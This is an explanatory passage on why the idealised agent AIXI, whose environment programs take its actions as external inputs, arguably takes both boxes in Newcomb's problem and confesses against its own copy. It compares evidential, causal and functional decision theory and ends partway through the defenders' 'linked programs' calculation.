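# Why AIXI cannot represent Newcomb-style dependence between its actions and the environment

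## AIXI, Newcomb's problem and actions as evidence

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, receives observations and rewards as it acts, and chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects over its lifetime. To predict rewards, it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives shorter programs more weight and discards those whose output conflicts with its experience. Nobody can run AIXI, because no algorithm can exactly compute the sum over all programs that its definition requires. Theorists use it as a benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight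 on simpler ones.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor forecasts what you will do and arranges your payoffs accordingly before you act. The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about what you should choose, and much of the disagreement is about whether you should treat your own action as evidence about things it cannot affect.

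Newcomb's problem is awkward for AIXI because Hutter defined the agent so that its actions enter its hypotheses as inputs from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking of themselves as part of the game's computation. Critics say that such an agent cannot treat its choice as evidence of what the predictor has done, and that it takes both boxes and gets the small prize. Whether they are right depends partly on the details of the puzzle, but more on the details of AIXI's formula.

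### The two boxes

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the standard version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an agent may take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing.

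| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers read this table one column at a time. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both pays $1,000 more, and nothing the agent does now can change what it holds. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the argument with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" if the opaque box is empty, so that you get at least the $1,000, and she will also signal "both" if it holds the million. Since you already know what she would advise, you might as well take both boxes even if you have no such friend.

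One-boxers argue that money is the only thing at stake, and that nearly everyone who took one box got a million while nearly everyone who took both got a thousand. Two-boxers reply that a choice can be correlated with wealth without causing it, just as people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy but didn't get rich by booking business class. On their view, the millionaires should have taken both boxes, because the million was already there and they would have got another thousand.

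Neither two-boxing nor one-boxing has majority support among philosophers. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. A 2020 survey of professional philosophers found 39.0% for two-boxing and 31.2% for one-boxing.

### Two ways to compute an expectation

The two answers correspond to two general theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the act with the best expected effects. Both multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results, and they differ only in which probability they use.

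Let a be the act, e the outcome, and s a hidden state, meaning a fact unknown to the agent that influences both the act and the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is ultimately the trait of the agent that the predictor detected. That trait leads to the choice and, through the prediction, determines what goes into the box. Since the contents follow from the prediction, s can stand for the contents. In a diagram, arrows run from s to a, from s to e, and from a to e. The joint probability is then the product of one factor for each node, conditional on the nodes that point to it: P(s) for the hidden state, P(a | s) for the act, and P(e | s, a) for the outcome.

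Under EDT the agent conditions on the act in the ordinary way, as it would on any other piece of information:

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

Under CDT the agent treats the act as an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation writes do(a). The do-operator sets the action to a chosen value and deletes the factor P(a | s), that is, it cuts the arrow running into the action. The other factors stay as they were. The result is

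$$P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

EDT weights the hidden states by P(s | a), while CDT weights them by P(s). A barometer illustrates the difference. A falling needle is evidence of rain, but if you push the needle down with your finger, you learn nothing about the weather, because your finger has replaced the needle's usual cause. CDT treats every deliberate act like that push. Everitt and colleagues note that the do-operator only makes sense once somebody has specified a causal graph. A table of probabilities alone doesn't determine which arrows to cut.

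If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a full box given one-boxing is (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99. The probability given two-boxing is 0.01.

| | EDT, using P(s \| a) | CDT, using P(s) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 |
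| Both boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 | 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 |

Under EDT the agent takes one box, by a margin of $979,000, and under CDT it takes both, by a margin of $1,000. The CDT margin does not depend on the even odds. If the agent's credence that the box is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both boxes whatever the value of p.

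EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip. If the predictor's accuracy is q, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which is true for q above 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues take this low threshold as a reason not to dismiss the problem as science fiction. Employers guess whether their employees are trustworthy and parents guess what their children intend, usually better than chance. Someone who can read an artificial agent's source code could predict its actions much more accurately.

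EDT also gives counterintuitive answers in some cases. In one that Everitt and colleagues discuss, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. An agent is handed a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause the infection, but people with the parasite pet kittens more often than people without it. An EDT agent therefore treats petting as evidence of infection and refrains. A CDT agent pets the kitten, which seems sensible. As in Newcomb's problem, a hidden state influences both the act and the outcome, but here intuition seems to favor CDT instead of EDT.

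### The prisoner's dilemma

A predictor is only one way for an agent's choice to carry information about something it doesn't cause. Another agent who thinks alike will do just as well. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma two suspects decide separately, once, whether to confess or stay silent. These are the prison terms for the suspect whose choice labels the row:

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
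|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years | 0 years |
| Stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet they serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. In more abstract versions, staying silent is called "cooperating" and confessing is called "defecting".

Suppose your partner is similar enough to you that you are 80% confident she will do whatever you do. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* leaves the calculation as an exercise. On the evidential calculation, you expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if you confess and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you stay silent, so you stay silent. On the causal calculation, your partner confesses with a fixed probability p whatever you do. You then expect 5p years if you confess and 1 + 7p years if you stay silent, so you confess.

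The extreme version is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the partner is an exact copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that the two theories can lead identical agents to opposite choices. Classical game theory, which is based on CDT, requires both copies to defect. A copy that reasons evidentially expects its twin to make the same decision, so it in effect compares five years in prison if both defect with one year if both cooperate, and it cooperates.

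### Solomonoff's weighting of programs

AIXI's beliefs come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In the problem he addressed, bits arrive one at a time, and an observer who takes no actions tries to predict the next one without knowing what produces them.

Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program, and let flips of a fair coin supply the bits of its program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of length ℓ is 2 to the power −ℓ. A ten-bit program therefore turns up about once in a thousand tries and a twenty-bit program about once in a million. Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the chance that a machine fed in this way prints something that begins with x:

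$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star stands for any continuation. Every program that reproduces the data contributes to the sum, and the shortest ones dominate it, so nobody has to decide in advance which hypotheses to consider. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is ξ(x1) divided by ξ(x).

The method learns quickly. Suppose that a computable distribution μ generates the bits. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper in which Hutter introduced AIXI, cites Solomonoff's result that the squared differences between the predictions of ξ and those of μ have a finite expected total over the infinite sequence. Up to an additive constant, that total is at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Because the total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must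 shrink toward zero, and the bound is lower when μ is simpler.

Some programs print x and then halt, or compute forever without printing another symbol. They count towards ξ(x) but not towards ξ(x0) or ξ(x1), so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than the probability of x. Mathematicians call an assignment with this kind of shortfall a semimeasure. The missing probability is the chance that the sequence stops after x.

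### Environments that take actions as input

To get from a predictor to an agent, Hutter added a second participant. Time runs in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment answers with a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The alternating record of actions and percepts is the history. (The 2000 paper writes y for actions, x for percepts and c for "credit", its word for reward. Later papers mostly write a, e and r.)

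Hutter's original model has two Turing machines, the agent and the environment, joined by a pair of tapes. Each machine writes on the tape that the other reads, and each has a working tape that the other cannot read. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and then writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Hutter calls machines that behave like this chronological. An environment program's output in a given cycle can depend on the actions up to and including that cycle's, but not on later ones. The program gets information about the agent only through the actions on the shared tape.

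The weighting of programs carries over almost unchanged. A hypothesis is now a chronological program q that reads actions and prints percepts, and its prior weight is again 2 to the power −ℓ(q). The probability of the percepts, for a given sequence of actions, is the total weight of the programs that would print those percepts in response to those actions:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

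The double bar separates the symbols that receive a probability, on its left, from those taken as given, on its right. Actions are on the right because, as Hutter writes, they "are always conditions". He calls them "pure spectators" when he extends Solomonoff's convergence proof to this setting.

For a fixed sequence of actions, the sum of ξ over all the percepts that might follow is at most one. It may be less, because environment programs can stop printing, just as Solomonoff's programs can. This makes ξ a chronological semimeasure. If the sum also runs over the actions, the total can exceed one, so ξ is not a semimeasure as a function of the whole history, as Wyeth and Hutter observe. ξ gives a separate set of predictions for each sequence of actions the agent might take, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the actions themselves.

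There is an equivalent way to write the mixture that is often handier. Instead of deterministic programs, sum over environments ν that may themselves involve chance, each with a prior weight w(ν) that is larger for simpler environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Hutter showed that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. Including noisy environments adds nothing essentially new, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

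### The AIXI equation

What remains is to choose. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compresses the whole agent into one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The AIXI equation is easiest to read from the right. U is the universal machine, q is an environment program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life; a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. The final sum adds the weights of all programs that, given the actions from cycle 1 to cycle m as input, print exactly the observations and rewards for those cycles. The actions, observations and rewards up to cycle k − 1 are the real history, so a program that would have printed anything different contributes nothing. Those from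 cycle k onwards are a possible future.

The expression in square brackets is the total reward in this future. The sums over o and r average that total over all possible percepts. The maximisations between those sums, one for each later cycle, each choose the best action given everything that would have happened by then. The "arg max" at the far left returns the current action that makes the whole expression largest. Maximising and averaging alternate, like a player's moves and the opponent's replies in a chess program's search tree, because a later action can depend on percepts that have already arrived but not on those still to come.

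*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the same definition more briefly, describing AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. Scaled-down approximations of AIXI can run on computers. Hutter's 2012 survey describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

The AIXI equation takes a maximum ("max") over actions, which matters for Newcomb's problem because it means that AIXI works out which action would be best but never estimates which one it is likely to take. A forecaster watching AIXI would instead assign probabilities to its actions, and might conclude that it will probably one-box.

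This makes AIXI similar to an older and simpler scheme that Everitt and colleagues call Savage decision theory, after the statistician Leonard Savage. In that scheme, a function maps each action a to a probability distribution P_a over percepts e, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can't state Newcomb's problem properly in this scheme without specifying the function. The agent follows EDT if the function is P(e | a) and CDT if it is P(e | do(a)). AIXI's mixture is a function of this sort, but the prior weights and the history determine it, rather than a person specifying it by hand.

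### How experience changes the weights

Hutter describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs that have become inconsistent with the history. A toy case from the 2000 paper illustrates this with two possible environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, starting with action 1 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every cycle, while starting with 0 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 in every cycle. In the other environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Hutter concludes that no agent without prior knowledge can do well in both.

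Suppose these two environments are the only candidates and the first has a program one bit shorter, which gives it twice the weight of the second, 2/3 against 1/3. Over 300 cycles, action 1 has an expected total reward of 200 and action 0 has 100, so the agent takes action 1. Taking the action leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent learns nothing from it about which environment it is in. It learns that from the first reward. A reward of 1 reduces the second program's weight to zero, and a reward of 0 does the same to the first.

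The general rule, which Meulemans and colleagues write out for environments that may involve chance, is Bayes' rule applied to percepts. Write h for the history before cycle t. After action a and percept e in that cycle, the weight of environment ν becomes

$$w(\nu\mid h\,a_t\,e_t)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability ν assigned to the observed percept, and the denominator is the probability the mixture assigned to it. If ν assigned the percept 0.9 and the mixture assigned it 0.6, the weight of ν increases by half. If ν assigned it 0.3 instead, the weight halves. A program that has stopped printing assigns zero probability to every percept, so its weight falls to zero when the next one arrives.

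The action appears in this formula only behind the bar. It picks out which of ν's predictions the percept will test, and it has no factor of its own. One might suspect that the notation has hidden such a factor, since the history does contain actions, and an unusual action ought perhaps to tell in favour of some worlds over others. The formula that Kim and Lee give for a whole history shows why it doesn't. When a policy π interacts with an environment ν, the probability of the resulting history is a product of two parts:

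$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})=\prod_{i\le t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\;\prod_{i\le t}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

To find the posterior weight of ν, multiply this by the prior w(ν) and divide by the same quantity summed over all environments. The left-hand product, which covers the actions, is identical for every ν, because each environment in the mixture faces the same policy. It cancels. The actions could only bear on the weights if different hypotheses made different predictions about what the agent will do, and chronological environment programs make none. (Some later variants of AIXI use hypotheses that predict actions too, and in those an action does shift the weights.)

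AIXI treats belief as causal decision theory (CDT) does, if the environments ν are taken as the hidden state s. Meulemans and colleagues describe CDT, for agents that act over many steps, as updating on percepts and not on actions. AIXI evaluates every candidate action using the same weights w(ν | h), just as CDT evaluates every act using the same P(s). The weights change only when a percept arrives, according to how well each environment predicted it, and not because of which action the agent took.

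## The case that AIXI must take both boxes

AIXI gives each environment program the same weight whichever action it is considering. Critics think that this settles what it does in Newcomb's problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. AIXI's actions enter its environment programs as inputs. The programs don't predict them.
2. To choose, AIXI runs every program that fits its history on both actions, one-boxing and two-boxing, and gives the program the same weight each time.
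3. The shortest programs that account for a good predictor fix the contents of the opaque box from facts available before AIXI chooses, such as what the predictor knows about AIXI. Call these fixed programs.
4. In every fixed program, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. AIXI therefore takes both boxes.
5. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. AIXI gets $1,000.

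Steps 1 and 2 restate the definition of AIXI, and step 4 needs only a short proof. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, which is a judgement about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

### Why a short program would fix the contents

By the time AIXI meets the predictor, it has presumably spent a long time in a world where money stays where people put it. The programs consistent with its observations contain something like physics. Such a program can handle the predictor without any additions, by simulating it as it studies AIXI, reaches a conclusion, and then puts the million in the box or leaves it out. AIXI chooses later, and its choice doesn't affect any of these steps.

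A program that ties the box's contents to the choice needs an extra rule that leaves the contents open until the action arrives as input, then fills the box to match. Everything else in the program's world already has a definite state before then. Critics liken this to magic or backward causation and expect the rule to make the program longer. Ten extra bits would cut the program's prior weight by a factor of about a thousand, and twenty by a factor of about a million.

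People who one-box don't usually believe in magic either. A one-boxer may think that the million is already in the box because she is predictably the sort of person who takes one box, and then she takes one box. AIXI can't reason like this. A program can simulate what the predictor believes about AIXI, but AIXI's next action still arrives from outside the program, and the program has to be ready for either one. On the critics' view, the only thing that could persuade AIXI to one-box is a program in which the action somehow reaches back to the box, and an experienced AIXI will have learned that the world doesn't work that way. (AIXI's defenders reply that the mixture does contain programs that tie the contents to the action, and that enough evidence could favor them.)

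Some defenders have disputed step 1 instead, but their reading conflicts with Hutter's definition, in which AIXI's programs receive the actions as input. They take the programs to have no input and to print whole histories, actions included. AIXI could then compare the histories in which it one-boxes with those in which it two-boxes, and it would find that it gets more money in the one-boxing histories. This reading is a fair description of some later agents.

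### The proof

Suppose that every program that fits the history h is fixed and keeps printing whichever action AIXI takes, and that rewards after this choice don't depend on it. Let w(ν | h) be the posterior weight of program ν, with the weights adding up to one, and let p_ν be the probability that the opaque box is full according to ν. Because ν is fixed, p_ν is the same whether AIXI takes one box or two. The expected reward from one-boxing is

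$$V(\text{one})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,p_\nu\cdot 1{,}000{,}000$$

and the expected reward from two-boxing is

$$V(\text{two})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\big[\,p_\nu\cdot 1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000\,\big]=V(\text{one})+1{,}000$$

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, however many programs there are and whatever their weights. For example, suppose three programs survive, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The box is empty in the first, full in the second, and equally likely to be either in the third. One-boxing is then worth 0.2 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $250,000, and two-boxing is worth $251,000. As long as the surviving programs are fixed, new evidence can only change both figures by the same amount.

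This holds even if AIXI has excellent evidence that the predictor is reliable, such as having watched a thousand other people play and seen the predictor get 990 of them right. A fixed program can easily explain this record by simulating both the predictor and the players, including the traits that lead some players to one-box and that the predictor detects. For each of these people, the choice and the contents of the box have a common cause inside the program. AIXI would therefore bet that the next person to take one box will find a million dollars in it. But it doesn't draw the same conclusion about itself, because its own action is an input to the program and nothing inside the program causes that action.

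In step 5, the predictor doesn't have to evaluate the AIXI equation, which nobody can compute. It can predict two-boxing by following the short argument above. (Whether AIXI's own hypotheses can include a predictor of AIXI is a separate question.) In a program that simulates the predictor following this argument, the opaque box will be empty. If such programs dominate the mixture, AIXI expects that box to be empty, values one-boxing at roughly $0 and two-boxing at roughly $1,000, and takes both boxes.

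So AIXI can be right about what is in the box, but critics object that it is wrong about what would have happened if it had one-boxed. If the AIXI equation had yielded one-boxing, the predictor would have worked that out too, and the box would have held a million dollars. Causal decision theorists wouldn't accept this objection, since they think an agent facing an empty box should at least take the thousand.

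### The missing common cause

Critics say that AIXI can't form the correct model of Newcomb's problem, in which its action and the prediction have a common cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) includes a diagram that makes it easy to see what is missing.

They start with three ordinary nodes: the agent's decision D, the prediction P and the payoff U. Arrows run from D and P to U. They then add "mechanism" nodes, which set how the ordinary nodes behave. The mechanism behind the decision is the agent's decision rule, written D̃, which specifies what the agent does given whatever it observes. In a problem with a single decision, this rule is the agent's whole policy. The mechanism behind the prediction, P̃, is whatever determines the forecast. An arrow runs from D̃ to P̃, because what the predictor forecasts depends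 on the agent's policy. This connects the decision to the payoff by a second route, which runs through the policy:

$$D\leftarrow\tilde D\rightarrow\tilde P\rightarrow P\rightarrow U$$

MacDermott and colleagues use the diagram to compare three decision theories. An EDT agent conditions on D. Its decision is evidence about its policy, and therefore about the prediction and the money, so it one-boxes. A CDT agent intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from D̃ to D. Its decision is then no longer evidence about the prediction, so it two-boxes. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent rival to both, the agent chooses the rule it wants every instance of its decision procedure to follow, instead of choosing a single action. In the diagram, this means intervening on D̃, which affects the prediction, so an FDT agent one-boxes.

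AIXI's own diagram is much smaller. Leaving aside the history so far, the action a and the environment ν affect the percept e, and that's all:

$$a\rightarrow e\leftarrow\nu$$

The graph has no node for AIXI's policy. The AIXI equation does define a policy, and someone describing AIXI from the outside could add a node for it. But the environments in AIXI's mixture receive only its actions, so none of them has the arrow from the policy that an accurate model of the predictor needs.

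AIXI therefore differs slightly from an ordinary CDT agent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a CDT agent can use a model with mechanism nodes. Such an agent may know that it is a two-boxer and conclude that the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. It ignores the link between its policy and its action only when it compares its options, whereas AIXI's model does not contain that link.

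AIXI would therefore still take both boxes if it used the evidential formula. The probability that AIXI takes a given action is the same in every environment, so it cancels when AIXI conditions on that action, just as the probabilities of its past actions do. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same result when nothing in the model affects the action. AIXI would need different hypotheses to treat its choice as evidence about the predictor.

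MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure the probabilities a CDT agent needs. An experimenter finds many similar agents facing the same problem, assigns each an action at random, and records the payoffs. The experimenter must be outside the system so that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. AIXI in effect treats each of its choices as such an assignment. This would be harmless if the predictor couldn't foresee AIXI's choices, but in Newcomb's problem it can.

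### Playing against a copy

In 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a similar argument about the prisoner's dilemma on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He was criticizing AIXItl, a version of AIXI made computable by limiting programs to a length l and a computation time t. AIXItl is still impractically slow, since its running time grows as t × 2^l. In a 2000 paper, Hutter argued that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits.

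Yudkowsky said there was a fair and physically possible challenge, scored only by reward, that a human could pass and AIXItl could not. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that it involved Gödel statements, which are true mathematical statements that a given formal system can't prove. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would probably beat humans at those, because it could learn from its rewards which statements to call true. He thought AIXItl would instead do badly in situations like a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, because it can't reason about itself.

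The dominance proof also applies to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of AIXItl. As long as AIXItl assigns the same probability to its partner confessing whatever AIXItl itself does, it confesses, as a CDT agent would. Its copy does the same, and they serve five years each. Two copies of an agent that recognizes the symmetry would both stay silent and serve one year each.

Whether this refutes Hutter's claim about AIXItl depends on what is held fixed when comparing two agents. Against an agent that always stays silent, AIXItl can confess and go free, which is better than anything the silent agent could get by staying silent. AIXItl does worse only if each agent has to play against a copy of itself, because replacing the agent then also replaces its partner. Defenders of AIXItl can argue that the two agents then face different environments. Yudkowsky's side can argue that an agent made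 of copyable software should expect to meet this situation, and that a standard of intelligence ought to cover it.

Some replies debated whether staying silent is the right answer. Wei Dai, who later devised updateless decision theory, pointed out that game theorists don't generally accept "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same decision and choose accordingly. Yudkowsky answered with a rule Dai had formulated, which evaluates an action by weighting each possible state of the world by the probability that it is the actual state if you choose that action. If you and your copy run the same decision process, your copy stays silent when you do, so the rule favors silence. Yudkowsky added that this doesn't require altruism, since you can apply the rule while caring only about your own sentence. He proposed that an agent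 should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision process everywhere, which is close to what FDT now recommends.

Later sceptics objected that the critics judged agents by a few hand-picked games, and that for every game that rewards an agent for recognizing its copies, someone can invent another that punishes it for doing so. But the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interests, and the objection doesn't show that AIXItl does well in it.

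*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic named Rob and a fictional defender named Xia, explains why an AIXI-type agent would miss the symmetry. Xia observes that human brains are computable, so AIXI can predict other people as well as anyone can. Rob agrees, but says he also thinks of himself as similar to those people, so if he sees what a drug does to them, he can infer what it would do to him. According to Rob, neither of two physically identical AIXI-type agents could ever draw a direct inference from its twin's computations to its own. AIXI is uncomputable, so it isn't among its own computable hypotheses, and AIXItl is too big to be among its own small ones.

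Xia replies that any better agent humans might build will presumably be computable, so AIXI's mixture already contains a program for it. A large enough AIXItl even contains a simulation of Rob thinking about AIXItl, and Xia asks whether it could learn to use what the simulated Rob knows. Rob answers that programs gain weight only by predicting AIXI's percepts, so a program that models AIXI's situation correctly gains nothing from doing so unless it predicts better than simpler programs. Much of the dialogue is about whether AIXI can understand that a falling anvil would destroy it, but Rob's answer also applies to Newcomb's problem. Even if a program simulated a philosopher who understands the puzzle perfectly and knows that AIXI's choice and the prediction have a common cause, AIXI would still run that program on both actions and give it the same weight each time.

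### An agent outside its environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces this sort of problem to the assumption that an agent stands outside the world it acts on. The paper contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his head and look for the inputs that give the best results. Emmy is "playing real life". She is part of the environment she wants to influence, and her choice is just another fact about that environment.

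Demski and Garrabrant offer AIXI as a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei. They call such agents "dualistic" because the agent and the environment are made of different stuff and interact only through set channels. This is literally true of AIXI, which is uncomputable, while the environments it considers are computable. An embedded agent like Emmy is smaller than her environment, so the environment may have room for copies of her or for accurate predictions of what she will do. Demski and Garrabrant say that if there are two copies of Emmy with the same code and experiences, whether she should choose as if she controlled both depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself". AIXI's definition fixes that boundary in advance, around a single stream of actions.

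Simply giving AIXI knowledge of its own behavior would be a mistake. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent with such knowledge can run into trouble even when choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and calculating the expected value of taking the $10 means dividing by zero.

Agents that reason by logical proof can do even worse. Suppose an agent will take the $5 if it can prove the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If it found a proof, it would take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for the agent to prove it. If the agent searches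 for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

AIXI avoids both traps because it never predicts its own action and can always run its programs with either action as input. Critics blame this feature for two-boxing, but it also lets AIXI take the larger bill.

### When both boxes are transparent

The argument against AIXI is stronger in one respect in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if and only if it has predicted that the agent will take only that box upon seeing the million. An agent who would do so finds the box full and leaves with $1,000,000, while an agent who would take both finds it empty and leaves with $1,000.

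In the original problem, AIXI sees what was in the opaque box only after acting. A program could in principle compute the contents from the action, so the critics had to argue that such programs are too long to matter. In this version, AIXI sees the contents before it acts. AIXI's programs are chronological, so none of them can compute those contents from a choice AIXI hasn't made yet.

Suppose the programs still consistent with AIXI's observations pay out the money it can see in the boxes. If the box is full, AIXI gets $1,001,000 from two-boxing and $1,000,000 from one-boxing. If it is empty, AIXI gets $1,000 from two-boxing and nothing from one-boxing. AIXI therefore takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor, foreseeing this, leaves the box empty. The argument depends on the assumption about payouts, because a program could instead make the money vanish from a full box when AIXI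 reaches for both, or stop producing output at that point.

AIXI would see no advantage in planning to one-box, even if it knew about the problem well in advance. A plan to one-box if it sees the million is valuable only if having the plan makes a full box more likely. In a chronological program, the probability of seeing a full box can depend on what AIXI has done by then, but not on what it plans to do afterwards.

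It's tempting to treat this as another case of AIXI reasoning causally when it ought to reason evidentially. But an EDT agent takes both boxes here too. Once it has seen what the box holds, its choice can't tell it anything more about the contents. In the diagram that MacDermott and colleagues use, observing the prediction blocks the route by which the decision was evidence about the money. The table compares the recommendations, assuming for AIXI that all its surviving programs are fixed:

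| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent, million visible | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Stay silent |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Confess |
| FDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| AIXI | Both boxes | Both boxes | Confess |

Only FDT recommends leaving the visible thousand dollars, because it evaluates the policy of one-boxing on seeing the million, and agents with that policy are the ones who see it. Since EDT also takes both boxes here, the ban on percepts that depend on later actions can't be what makes AIXI differ from an EDT agent. In the original problem, where CDT and EDT disagree, AIXI sees the contents only after it has chosen, so the ban allows a program to make them depend on AIXI's choice.

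## The case that AIXI can tie the prediction to its action

AIXI's defenders point out that its mixture contains every chronological program, including "linked programs" that wait for the action and then fill the opaque box to match. The proof that AIXI takes both boxes assumes that no linked program survives, and the defenders think this assumption is wrong.

### How a linked program works

Suppose AIXI makes its choice in cycle 50. In cycles 1 to 49, a linked program prints exactly the same percepts as an ordinary physics program, including the predictor, its explanation of the rules, and a closed box. In cycle 50, as in every cycle, the linked program reads the action before it prints a percept. If the action is one-boxing, it prints an image of a million dollars and a matching reward. If the action is two-boxing, it prints an image of an empty box and a reward of $1,000.

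This doesn't break any of Hutter's rules. The program is chronological, so its percepts in cycles 1 to 49 must not depend on AIXI's action in cycle 50, and they don't. The percept in cycle 50 can depend on that action.

There are several ways to write such a program. It could leave the contents of the box undefined until something depends on them. It could simulate two branches of the world from the moment the predictor fills the box, and discard one when the action arrives. Or it could work like a theorem prover, with the laws of physics as axioms. Each action would add an axiom about the wires that control AIXI's body, and the program would print whichever percept it could prove. This program wouldn't have to work through events in order, so a constraint that the predictor is right could settle the contents of the box once the action is known. Critics reply that the prover would still need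 ordinary physics to explain how the predictor walks, talks and thinks, so adding the constraint would make the program longer, and a predictor that is right only 99% of the time would need a longer constraint.

### How much weight linked programs need

Let l be the total posterior weight of the linked programs, and suppose that all the other surviving programs are fixed. Let p be the probability of a full box according to the fixed programs. As before, suppose that later rewards don't depend on this choice. Then

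$$V(\text{one})=l\cdot 1{,}000{,}000+(1-l)\,p\cdot 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$V(\text{two})=l\cdot 1{,}000+(1-l)\,(p\cdot 1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000)$$

and the difference is

$$V(\text{one})-V(\text{two})=1{,}000{,}000\cdot l-1{,}000$$

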